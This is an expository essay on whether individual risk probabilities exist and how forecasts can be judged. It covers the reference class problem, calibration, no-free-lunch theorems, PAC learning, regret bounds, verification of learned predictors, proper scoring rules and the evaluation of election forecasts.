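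De Finetti could also explain why people with personal probabilities should care about frequencies. A series of events is exchangeable for someone who thinks the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. In 1937 he proved that such a person must be certain that the frequency in an endless series will settle at some limit, and must adopt that limit, once they learn it, as the probability of each event. People who agree that a series is exchangeable will therefore agree on the probability once they know this frequency, without assuming that true probabilities exist. They also do not have to think that the cases are alike. A teacher who knows nothing about a class can treat the students' exam results as exchangeable, even though some students are cleverer than others. Once the teacher learns that Karl is brilliant, the teacher should no longer use the class's failure rate as the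 probability that Karl will fail.

The drawback of this view is that a single coherent forecast can hardly be incorrect. If Clara's doctor puts her risk at 12% and a friend puts it at 1%, neither has made a mistake. Kyburg complains that any pattern of beliefs that satisfies the rules of probability is then as good as any other. A doctor who wants more than coherence has to decide which patients to treat as exchangeable with Clara, and so faces the reference class problem again. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this point against Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors read probabilities about individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty is knowing which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

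### A problem for everyone

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every main interpretation of probability, although most people had seen it as an objection to frequentism. The classical theory counts equally possible cases. If we describe two coin tosses by the number of heads, there are three cases, and the probability of two heads is 1/3. If we also consider the order, there are four cases, and the probability is 1/4. The logical theory holds that a body of evidence fixes how strongly to believe a hypothesis, but there is no agreed way to calculate this. Rudolf Carnap, one of its main advocates, eventually let the answer depend on a parameter that each person chooses.

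Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem, including a subjectivism that requires only coherence. Hájek calls these "no-theory theories" because they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by probabilities.

Hájek thinks that part of the problem disappears if we take conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that Clara falls ill is 12% given that she smokes and 1% given that she runs marathons. These statements don't conflict, because they use different conditions. But Clara still has to decide whether to have a scan, and Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't tell her which condition to use. Höltgen adds that even a chosen condition may not determine a single probability, since two mortality tables can give different rates for people of the same description.

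### Angelina Jolie's 87%

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about her decision to have both breasts removed. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". Dawid suggests that the figure came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave a risk of *up to* 87% by age 70 for carriers of faulty BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes. If so, the 87% was the top of a range for a large group rather than an estimate specific to Jolie. The US National Cancer Institute later put the risk for BRCA1 carriers at 55% to 65%.

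Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat a group's rate as her own risk. To do this, a frequentist has to believe that all carriers are alike in every relevant respect, and a subjectivist has to know nothing that sets Jolie apart from the other carriers. Neither condition is realistic. Dawid defines Jolie's "deep" risk as the stable value the rate would reach as we add more and more detail about her. But he sees no clear reason why the rate should settle, and the evidence would be hard to collect because the matching group soon shrinks to one person.

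Dawid therefore also works in the opposite direction, from individuals to groups. A forecaster uses a stated body of information to give a probability to each person in an endless line. The forecasts must match the outcomes on average, both for everyone and within every group that the same information can pick out. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is right on average but fails on the odd-numbered days. In 1985 Dawid proved that if two sets of forecasts use the same information and pass all these tests, they must converge. This comes close to giving each person a true probability, without assuming that one exists.

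However, the theorem is about the endless line, so a forecaster could change the numbers for Clara and a million others and still pass. There is also no general method for computing forecasts that will pass. Finally, the numbers depend on the information used. Suppose a blood test divides the people whose forecast was 40% into two equal groups, with forecasts of 10% and 70%. The forecasts with and without the blood test can both pass, each relative to its own information.

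Dawid concludes that individual risk remains elusive, and he denies that objective individual risks exist. He still thinks the idea has practical uses. If he had to assess a prisoner up for parole, he would state the odds at which he would bet on the prisoner committing a violent offence, and others could judge from his past forecasts whether to take him seriously. He also suggests that the law could specify which characteristics an assessment should use. Forecasts based on only a few characteristics distinguish less finely between people, but it is easier to make them match the observed frequencies.

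### Probabilities as products of a method

Höltgen also thinks there are no true probabilities to find, but says Jolie was right to treat 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that the number came from a model and wasn't a property of her body. Her doctors predicted her risk by ignoring everything about her except her sex and a gene mutation, and looking up a rate.

What makes one method better than another is then its success on a set of cases, which Höltgen measures by finite calibration. Forecasts p₁, …, p_d are calibrated for the outcomes y₁, …, y_d if

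p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d.

Five patients have forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for falling ill. The forecasts add up to 2, so they are calibrated on this set if exactly two patients fall ill, no matter which two. The usual definition of calibration groups cases with the same prediction, but here the user may choose any set that matters. Höltgen therefore doesn't regard the reference class problem as a problem. Different methods succeed on different sets, and people can pick the method that suits their purpose.

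He also explains why a method's past success is some guide to its future success. If a method overstates the risk by 0.2 on average in a large population, it will seem accurate to within 0.05 in at most about 10% of all possible samples of 200 cases, and in at most 0.4% of samples of 500. This helps only if the sample is unbiased, which we can't guarantee by calculation.

A believer in objective chance will not be satisfied with this criterion. If we swap the forecasts of the first and last patients, so that the one who had 0.1 now has 0.8, the total is still 2. If the first patient is in perfect health and the last is gravely ill, the new forecasts are plainly worse, but they are equally well calibrated on this set. Höltgen can reply that they would fail on a smaller set, such as the gravely ill. But if we shrink the sets to one person each, only forecasts of 0 and 1 can pass. Höltgen accepts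 this, and argues that we should judge whole policies for acting on forecasts instead of single decisions.

The believer can also object that true probabilities could exist even if every probability we state comes from a method, just as patients have temperatures even though every reading comes from a thermometer. Höltgen's best answer is his roulette example. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted where the ball would land better than equal odds did. Better thermometers agree more closely on the temperature, whereas better information about the ball moves the forecast for each pocket away from equal odds and towards 0 or 1. The equal odds seemed objective only because gamblers normally have no such information.

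Someone who believes in true probabilities may say that Thorp and Shannon came closer to the real chance. The believer doesn't need this defence for a radioactive atom, because closer inspection changes nothing. Höltgen points out that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and that experiments cannot distinguish them from the others. That leaves open whether atoms have objective chances, but doesn't show that they lack them. His case is much stronger for everyday forecasts. Even if quantum chances exist, nobody could calculate one for a coin toss, let alone for Clara's illness, and it might be far from any forecast that people can make.

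### 59,400 models

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of method can matter for a real patient. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, they trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients from Leuven, Belgium. Every model could use the same six predictors: the patient's age, the tumour's size, its share of solid tissue, the level of a blood marker called CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small outgrowths with blood flow.

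The models differed in ways that would seem unremarkable in any single study. The team used 33 ways of building a model, from variants of logistic regression to large collections of decision trees, and six ways of measuring the tumour and handling missing data. The training patients came from one of three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. The team trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples of 400 patients. They then repeated the training with samples of 2,000 and 10,000, using synthetic patients generated from the real records to have enough data. For each of the 100 test patients, they measured the width of the range that held the middle 95% of the estimates.

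| Patients in each training sample | Average width, one method | Average width, all methods |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

More data removes most of the disagreement between models built with a single method, but barely reduces it across all methods. For one patient, the predicted risks covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1 even with the largest samples. Doctors commonly use a risk of 10% as the threshold for specialised surgery, and for the average patient about 11% of the models put the risk on the other side of that threshold from the majority. Yet given one patient with cancer and one without, the models on average assigned the higher risk to the patient with cancer about 93% of the time.

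Barreñada and colleagues write that "truly individual risks do not exist", because each patient belongs to an unlimited number of groups. They also conclude that a model can improve care across a population even though its estimate for any one patient is very uncertain. They want algorithms to inform clinical decisions, not dictate them.

The experiment isn't evidence for that last claim, because it used the same six predictors throughout. If we fix the hospital and the way of measuring each predictor, and assume a stable population of patients, there is one rate of malignancy for each combination of values. Models that settle on different rates as the data grow can't all be right. This part of the spread shows only that the right answer is unknown, and Barber's theorems explain why it may stay unknown. Roth and Tolbert argue that when two models disagree about many patients, the disagreement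 can reveal an error in one of them, but this doesn't determine the probability for a single patient.

The 59,400 models also varied in quality. Even with samples of 10,000, the weakest model ranked pairs of patients correctly only 83% of the time, and some models had no value for deciding on surgery. So some of the spread comes from models that a careful doctor would reject.

Changing the hospital or the definition of solid tissue, however, changes the group whose rate the model estimates, so the rates in Rome and Leuven can differ without either being wrong. The average width of 0.39 reflects both these differences and error. Adding a seventh predictor would change the group again, and the reference class argument does apply here, because no amount of data alone can determine how many predictors to use.

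By the time a doctor uses one of these models, the tumour is already either benign or malignant. If the correct forecast is the physical chance, then it is 0 or 1 for every patient, and 0.3 is always wrong. But a surgeon who has six measurements and no biopsy wants to know what share of similar tumours are malignant, and that share depends on which tumours count as similar.

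## Can one predictor be right in every possible world?

A sorting program works on every list. Its user doesn't have to know where the numbers came from or assume they follow a pattern. An opponent who has read the program can choose a list that takes a long time to sort, but not one that comes out in the wrong order. We could ask for something similar from a forecasting program without mentioning true probabilities. Whatever the outcomes are, its forecasts should at least come close to them eventually.

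### An opponent who knows the rule

Suppose a forecaster uses a fixed rule to calculate a probability of rain, p, from the weather so far. An opponent knows the rule and controls the weather. Each day the opponent calculates p, makes it rain if p is below 1/2, and keeps the day dry otherwise.

If it rains exactly on the days when the forecast probability of rain, p, is below 1/2, the forecast is off by more than 1/2 on rainy days and by at least 1/2 on dry days. The squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 for rain and 0 for dry, is therefore at least 1/4 every day. This means no fixed rule can guarantee a squared error below 1/4, and always forecasting 1/2 gives exactly 1/4 in any weather.

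Laplace's rule, for example, gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next day will be wet after k wet days out of n.

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | dry | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | wet | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | dry | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | wet | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | dry | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | wet | 0.33 |

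The weather alternates forever, which is easy to predict, but Laplace's rule never does better than always forecasting 1/2. Adding a check for alternating weather would produce another fixed rule, and the opponent can choose a sequence that the new rule also predicts badly.

The argument doesn't need a real opponent. Because the rule is fixed, anyone could write down the whole bad sequence before the first day, and the weather could happen to follow it. The argument does need a fixed rule, because forecasters who choose their numbers partly at random can stay calibrated even against an opponent. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) point out in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* that all the methods that achieve this are randomised.

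### Putnam, Oakes and Dawid

Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who he thought was looking for a universal formal method of learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces the argument to two conditions on such a method. First, it should eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning that on any sequence a computer program could print, the probability it gives to the actual next outcome approaches 1. Second, it should be computable itself. No method meets both conditions. If a program can calculate the method's forecasts, a program can also calculate the opponent's sequence, and on that sequence the method never gives the actual next outcome a probability above 1/2.

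In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any of them could be calibrated on every possible sequence, and David Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none can. Oakes let the chance of rain depend on the forecast, so that a forecast of 20% makes the chance 70% and a forecast of 80% makes it 20%. Every possible forecast leads to a chance different from itself, so no forecast that keeps recurring matches the frequency of rain, even though a coherent forecaster gives this kind of failure a probability of zero.

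*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) credits Oakes and Dawid with a result that covers every fixed forecasting system, coherent or not. The argument uses the opponent's simple strategy, which makes it rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 1/2. Even if the days are split into only two groups, those with forecasts below 1/2 and the rest, the average forecast in each group differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 1/2.

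### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what are now called no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems seem to rule out a predictor that fails in one world but beats its rivals in most others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a bowl of oatmeal that is tasty or not on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning's oatmeal from the mornings before. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the remaining one. Every rule therefore has an average error rate of 1/2 across the eight histories.

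The general theorem concerns algorithms that learn a yes/no rule from records. Suppose that there are m possible feature values and that the algorithm receives n records, with n smaller than m. Count only its errors on feature values that do not appear in the records, and give equal weight to every way in which outcomes could depend on features. Then, for every algorithm,

average error on unseen cases = 1/2.

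On this measure, an algorithm that expects past patterns to continue does no better than one that expects them to reverse.

The theorem depends on giving every world equal weight. For yes/no outcomes, this is the same as tossing a fair coin for each person, which is how world A got its secret rule. One person's outcome then carries no information about anyone else's, so no algorithm can learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption, and that his critics were wrong to accept the burden of proving that the real world is more regular.

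The equality also depends on how we measure error. Under the same equal weighting, a probability forecast p has an average squared error of

(p² + (1 − p)²)/2 = 1/4 + (p − 1/2)².

This is smallest at p = 1/2, so even in this hopeless setting, the best forecasters are those that predict 1/2 every time.

A weaker result holds without the equal weighting. Suppose all possible cases are equally common and the records cover at most half of them. Then for every algorithm, there is a world where its expected error is at least 1/4 but another algorithm makes no errors. Averaged over all worlds, the first algorithm gets half the unseen cases wrong, so its average overall error is at least 1/4. Its error must be at least that high in some world, and an algorithm that always returns that world's rule makes no errors there.

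Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this weaker result but deny that it leaves learning algorithms without justification. It applies to algorithms whose only input is data. Many standard algorithms also need a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, returns the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the records. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

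√(ln N / 2n),

where N is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 10,000 records, this is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that returns the candidate with the *most* mistakes comes equally close to the worst candidate. Given the same candidates, there is good reason to prefer the first algorithm, whatever the distribution.

This justifies the algorithm but not the choice of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that any defence of that choice depends on further assumptions, which eventually lead back to David Hume's problem of why the past should be a guide to the future. They also note that the method is much harder to separate from the model in deep learning, which trains large neural networks.

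### Probably approximately correct

Leslie Valiant had already defined a relative standard of this kind in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses a class of candidate rules, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated failure rate δ. The records and all future cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and some candidate makes no errors. An algorithm learns the class if, given enough records from any such distribution, it returns a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule is only "probably" approximately correct because the sample may be unlucky.

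Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption that some candidate is perfect. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, describe this as the more realistic case, in which there is no "ground truth" for the labels. The algorithm must return a rule h such that

Pr[ loss of h ≤ lowest loss in the class + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution.

For yes/no rules, the loss is the share of errors. For predictors that give probabilities, it can be the average squared error.

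Suppose that a hospital has a million candidate yes/no rules and sets both ε and δ to 0.05. By a standard inequality, a rule's error rate on n records differs from its true error rate by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). The chance that this happens to any of N rules is at most N times as large. To keep it below δ, the hospital needs

n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / ε²,

which is about 14,000 records. No rule then looks more than 2.5 percentage points better or worse than it is, so the rule that looks best is at most 5 points worse than the real best. With a million times as many candidates, the hospital would need about 25,000 records. If it knew that one candidate was perfect, it could discard every rule that made a mistake, and about 340 records would be enough for the original million.

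Infinite classes require another measure of size. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The dimension is 1 for rules that label a patient ill when a blood marker reaches some cutoff, because no such rule can label a patient with a lower reading ill and one with a higher reading healthy. The number of records needed grows in proportion to this dimension. If the class contains every possible rule on an infinite set of cases, the dimension is infinite and no number of records is enough.

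Agnostic learning is a clear specification that real algorithms meet, but very different predictors can satisfy it depending on the class. In the class of constant forecasts, which give everyone the same probability, the forecast of 1/2 has the lowest average squared error, 1/4, in both world A and world B. It therefore meets the specification in world A, even though it is wrong by 1/2 about every person there. If the user adds world A's secret rule to the class, the same forecast no longer meets the specification in that world.

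### Regret

PAC learning assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the records. A changing climate violates this assumption, and so does an opponent. Regret makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. The user chooses a loss and a pool of other predictors, usually called experts. After any number of rounds,

regret = forecaster's total loss − total loss of the best expert.

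The logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, allows a particularly simple method. The forecaster starts with equal weights on the experts and announces the weighted average of their forecasts. After each outcome, the forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

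Suppose one expert always gives rain a probability of 90% and the other always 10%. The forecaster starts with equal weights, so its first forecast is 50%. If it rains, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the next forecast is 82%. After another wet day it is 89%. If the third day is also wet, the forecaster has given the three-day sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365. The experts gave it 0.729 and 0.001, which also average 0.365.

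In general, with N experts, the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence is the average of theirs, so it is at least 1/N of the best expert's. Taking logarithms shows that the regret is at most ln N on every possible sequence. With 1,000 experts, the bound is 6.9, or 0.0007 per day over 10,000 days.

The opponent can still make this forecaster do badly, but only with weather that every expert also predicts badly. If the opponent always picks an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2, the forecaster's loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69, each day, and at least 6,931 over the 10,000 days. Each of the 1,000 experts must then have lost at least 6,924, which is about the loss from forecasting 1/2 every day.

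If the pool contains every computable predictor, the weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many predictors, but the regret against each one still stays below a constant. However, Sterkenburg explains that the resulting forecaster is not computable. If it were, the opponent's sequence against it would also be computable, and the pool would contain a predictor that got every outcome right. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a version of this forecaster under weaker notions of computability, but Sterkenburg uses a more general form of Putnam's argument to show that it fails too. A forecaster that a computer can run needs a smaller pool, and if every expert in that pool is poor, a forecaster with low regret can be poor too.

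### A certificate for a learned predictor

A customer who buys a predictor might want proof that it is good, like the cut that proves a flow is maximum. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how a customer with little data could check a predictor from a company that may be dishonest. If the company is honest, the customer should, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept a predictor whose loss is within ε of the lowest in a chosen class. If the company is dishonest, the probability that the customer accepts a worse predictor should be at most δ, whatever the company sends.

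Proof that the company ran its training program correctly would not be enough, because the program could have run perfectly on bad data. The customer can easily estimate the predictor's loss from a modest number of fresh cases, but it is hard to know how well the other predictors in the class would have done. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error rate of 15% could be excellent or very poor.

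Rules with a single cutoff have a certificate that works much like a cut in max-flow. Suppose a company sells a rule that calls patients ill if a blood marker is 50 or higher, and the population looks like this.

| Marker | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 0% | 10% |
| 20 to 49 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 to 79 | 0% | 40% |
| 80 or higher | 10% | 0% |

The company's rule is wrong about 20% of people. To show that no other cutoff does much better, the company points to the 10% who are ill with a marker below 50 and the 10% who are healthy with a marker of 50 or higher. Any cutoff below 50 misclassifies all of the healthy group, and any cutoff of 50 or higher misclassifies all of the ill group, so every cutoff is wrong about at least 10% of people. The customer only has to confirm the size of the two groups in a fresh sample.

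Just as a cut gives an upper bound on every flow, this certificate gives a lower bound on the error of every cutoff. But the minimum cut always equals the maximum flow, while the best certificate can fall short of the lowest error. In this example, the lowest error of any cutoff is 20%, and no certificate of this kind can prove a bound above 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the gap is never worse than a factor of two, so the customer can be sure that the rule's error is at most about twice the lowest possible. The customer also has to rely on a random sample, which may be unrepresentative, while anyone can check a cut by adding up capacities.

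Checking a single cutoff takes about as much data as finding one. But when a rule combines d cutoffs, each for its own range of cases, learning it takes a number of records proportional to d, while checking it takes only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 cutoffs, checking takes roughly a hundredth as many records as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of rules for which checking takes nearly as much data as learning.

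In another of their protocols, the customer asks the company for the outcomes of particular cases, including some it already knows, so it is likely to catch false answers. Gur and colleagues later designed a protocol for rules that depend on only k of a case's yes/no features. If all combinations of features are equally common, the customer needs a number of examples proportional to 2ᵏ, however many features there are. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) extends the approach to learning goals other than low loss.

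The blood-marker certificate shows only that no other single cutoff does better, whereas a minimum cut shows that no larger flow through the network is possible. A rule that calls people ill if their marker is below 20 or from 50 to 79 would make no mistakes in this population. But that rule uses more than one cutoff, so it is outside the class being compared, and the company's rule still counts as the best even though it is wrong about one person in five.

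## Is the predictor with the lowest loss the correct one?

PAC learning and regret both compare predictors by their losses, so the result depends on which loss we choose. Suppose a weather service pays forecasters more for a lower absolute error, |p − y|, where p is the forecast probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. One forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 60%. If she reports 0.6, her expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she reports 1, her expected error is only 0.4, so she can expect to earn more by overstating the chance of rain.

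### Proper scoring rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier dealt with this problem in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. He chose squared loss, (p − y)², which forecasters now also call the Brier score. If the event happens with probability q, the expected loss of a forecast p is

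q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

A loss is a proper scoring rule if no forecast has a lower expected loss than q, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. John McCarthy first stated this condition clearly in 1956. Log loss is also strictly proper.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a general recipe for strictly proper rules. For losses on yes/no events, it starts with a curve between 0 and 1 that always bends downwards, such as p(1 − p). The losses for a forecast of 0.6 come from the tangent to the curve at 0.6. The tangent's height at the right-hand end (0.16) is the loss if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand end (0.36) is the loss if it doesn't. These are the squared losses. If the event has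 probability q, the expected loss is the tangent's height at q. Every tangent lies above the curve except where it touches it, so the expected loss is lowest when the forecast is q. Any other curve of this kind gives another strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many.

### How much a loss reveals about p\*

If we replace q with p\*(x) and average over all cases, the same calculation gives

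E[(p(x) − y)²] = E[(p(x) − p\*(x))²] + E[p\*(x)(1 − p\*(x))].

The first term on the right is the predictor's average squared distance from p\*. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which would remain even if the forecaster knew p\*.

That variance is the same for every predictor, so it cancels when we compare two of them on the same cases. If one has an expected loss of 0.20 and the other 0.18, the second's average squared distance from p\* is 0.02 smaller. We can estimate this difference without seeing any value of p\*. Gopalan and Hu write that the outcomes act as a proxy for p\*, and that the predictor with the lowest squared loss in a class is closest to p\*.

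But we can't tell from this how close the best predictor is. The constant forecast of 1/2 has the same loss in worlds A and B, but for opposite reasons.

| | Squared loss | Squared distance from p\* | Variance of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| World B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Gopalan and Hu note that a large loss can mean that nature is random, or that it follows a law too complex for any predictor in the class.

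A loss still gives some absolute information. The variance of a yes/no outcome is never below 0 or above 1/4, so

loss − 1/4 ≤ average squared distance from p\* ≤ loss.

If the expected loss is 0.30, the average squared distance from p\* must therefore be at least 0.05. If the expected loss is 0.01, that distance is at most 0.01, and the predictor is off by at most 0.1 on average. A hospital could estimate the loss from a fresh random sample without assuming anything about the shape of p\*. This comes close to a certificate, but it works only where the features almost determine the outcome. If the chance of rain is 60% every day, even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.24.

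Meteorologists often use another decomposition, which they can estimate from outcomes when many cases share each forecast:

loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Suppose a service forecasts an 80% chance of rain on half of all days and 20% on the other half, and it rains on 70% and 30% of those days respectively. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts and these frequencies, or 0.01. Discrimination is the average squared gap between these frequencies and the overall frequency of 50%, or 0.04. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome given only the overall frequency, or 0.25. The loss is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. As with worlds A and B, however, we can't tell from these three terms how much p\* varies among days with the same forecast.

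Losses on different sets of cases are also hard to compare. A forecaster in a desert where it rains on 2% of days can say 2% every day and have an average squared loss of about 0.02, far below what anyone could achieve in a changeable climate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons confuse the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the task. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score, which for squared loss is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's loss to the loss from always stating the local frequency.

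Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying loss is. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 50% will be scored on a single day. A reference forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. The skill score divides the forecaster's squared error by this reference loss, so the same error counts over five times as much on a dry day. The forecaster can therefore expect the best score by saying about 16%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

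### Proper rules can disagree

Suppose forecasters A and B give probabilities for six events, all of which happen. A says 0.5 every time. B says 0.999 five times and 0.001 once.

| | Total squared loss | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 4.16 |
| B | 0.998 | 6.91 |

B has the lower squared loss, but A has the lower log loss. Squared loss is never more than 1 for a single event, so B's five excellent forecasts outweigh the terrible one. Log loss has no upper limit. B's terrible forecast has a log loss of 6.9, and a forecast of 0 would have made it infinite.

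More data may not end such disagreements. Suppose a certain kind of flood has a 1% chance of happening each year. One forecaster always says 0.01%, and another always says 5%. The first is closer in squared distance, 0.0001 against 0.0016. But the first forecaster's expected log loss exceeds that of the true probability by 0.036, and the second's by only 0.025, because log loss penalises understating this risk a hundredfold more than overstating it fivefold. However many years pass, the first forecaster will do better on squared loss and the second on log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel say that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable.

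p\* has the lowest expected loss under every strictly proper scoring rule. But if p\* isn't among the predictors being compared, which predictor has the lowest loss may depend on the scoring rule.

### Reasons to choose one rule

One way to choose a scoring rule is by what people will do with the forecast. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule. For the person with the umbrella, a forecast's loss is whatever they lose by following it. Forecasts of 20% and 90% lead to the same choice, so they always get the same score, which makes this rule proper but not strictly proper. Someone with different losses will need a different rule.

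Log loss is a strong candidate for judging a whole record. Adding up the log losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the forecaster with the lower total gave the actual record a higher probability. A gave the six events together a probability of 1 in 64, and B about 1 in 1,005. Statisticians have long fitted models by this standard, called maximum likelihood.

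*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) proposes locality as a further criterion, which means the loss should depend only on the probability given to what happened. Suppose one forecaster says 50% rain and 50% snow, another says 50% rain, 25% snow and 25% sun, and it rains. Both gave rain the same probability, so their log losses are equal, but their squared losses, summed over the three outcomes, are 0.5 and 0.375. Log loss is essentially the only smooth proper rule that is local in this sense. But locality doesn't help choose between rules for yes/no events, because the probability of "yes" already determines the probability of "no".

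One argument for squared loss is that it treats opposite mistakes equally. Saying 1% when the true probability is 50% adds as much expected loss as saying 50% when it is 1%. Under log loss, the first mistake adds 1.61 and the second adds 0.64. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage, which implies that squared loss is essentially the only proper rule with this symmetry for yes/no events. Squared loss also keeps one extreme forecast, or one typing error, from deciding a long contest.

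These reasons for choosing the Brier score or log loss depend on what we want from a score, and none follows from the idea of a probability alone. People use both scores in practice. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses log loss.

### How many outcomes it takes

Even after we have chosen a rule, luck can hide the difference between two forecasters for a long time. Suppose that each of a series of independent events has a true probability of 0.6. One forecaster says 0.6 every time and the other says 0.5. When an event happens, the first gains 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 on the second. When it doesn't, the first loses 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The average advantage is

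0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 per event,

with a standard deviation of 0.098, almost ten times as large. After ten events, the worse forecaster is ahead about 37% of the time.

Over n events, the expected lead grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The lead reaches two standard deviations when 0.01n = 2 × 0.098√n, which gives n ≈ 384. If the true probability is q and the rival always says r, the general formula is

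n = 16q(1 − q) / (q − r)².

| True probability | Rival's forecast | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 384 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 1,536 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 38,400 |

Log loss doesn't help much, since the first comparison would take about 389 events. A weather service can collect 384 forecasts in just over a year, although it would need longer if wet days tend to come in runs. Other forecasters have to wait much longer.

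### American presidential elections

Several organisations publish each US presidential candidate's probability of winning. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) worked out how long it would take to tell whether these forecasts are any good. They first compared a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time with a pundit who tosses a coin. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had picked three of the last four winners. Such a forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of calling more elections correctly than the pundit.

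Grimmer and colleagues then used the Brier score. They assumed that the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. They compared an ideal forecaster, who always says 89%, with rivals who always state some lower number, and calculated how long the ideal forecaster would need for a 95% chance of having the better score.

| Rival's forecast | Years needed |
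|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 80% | 492 |
| 85% | 2,588 |

The paper mistakenly gives the same figures for average absolute error. The formula in its appendix implies that the ideal forecaster has the lower absolute error whenever the favourite has won more than half of the elections, so five elections would be enough against any of these rivals. A forecaster who always said 100% would beat the ideal forecaster just as quickly, for the same reason the weather forecaster did better by calling rain certain.

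Forecasters also predict the result in each state, which seems to provide fifty tests per election. But if the polls overstate one party's support in Ohio, they probably do so in Michigan as well. Grimmer and colleagues show that if forecasting successes in any two states have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy over T elections with N states is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. More states shrink only the first term. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, fifty states are worth fewer than five independent ones.

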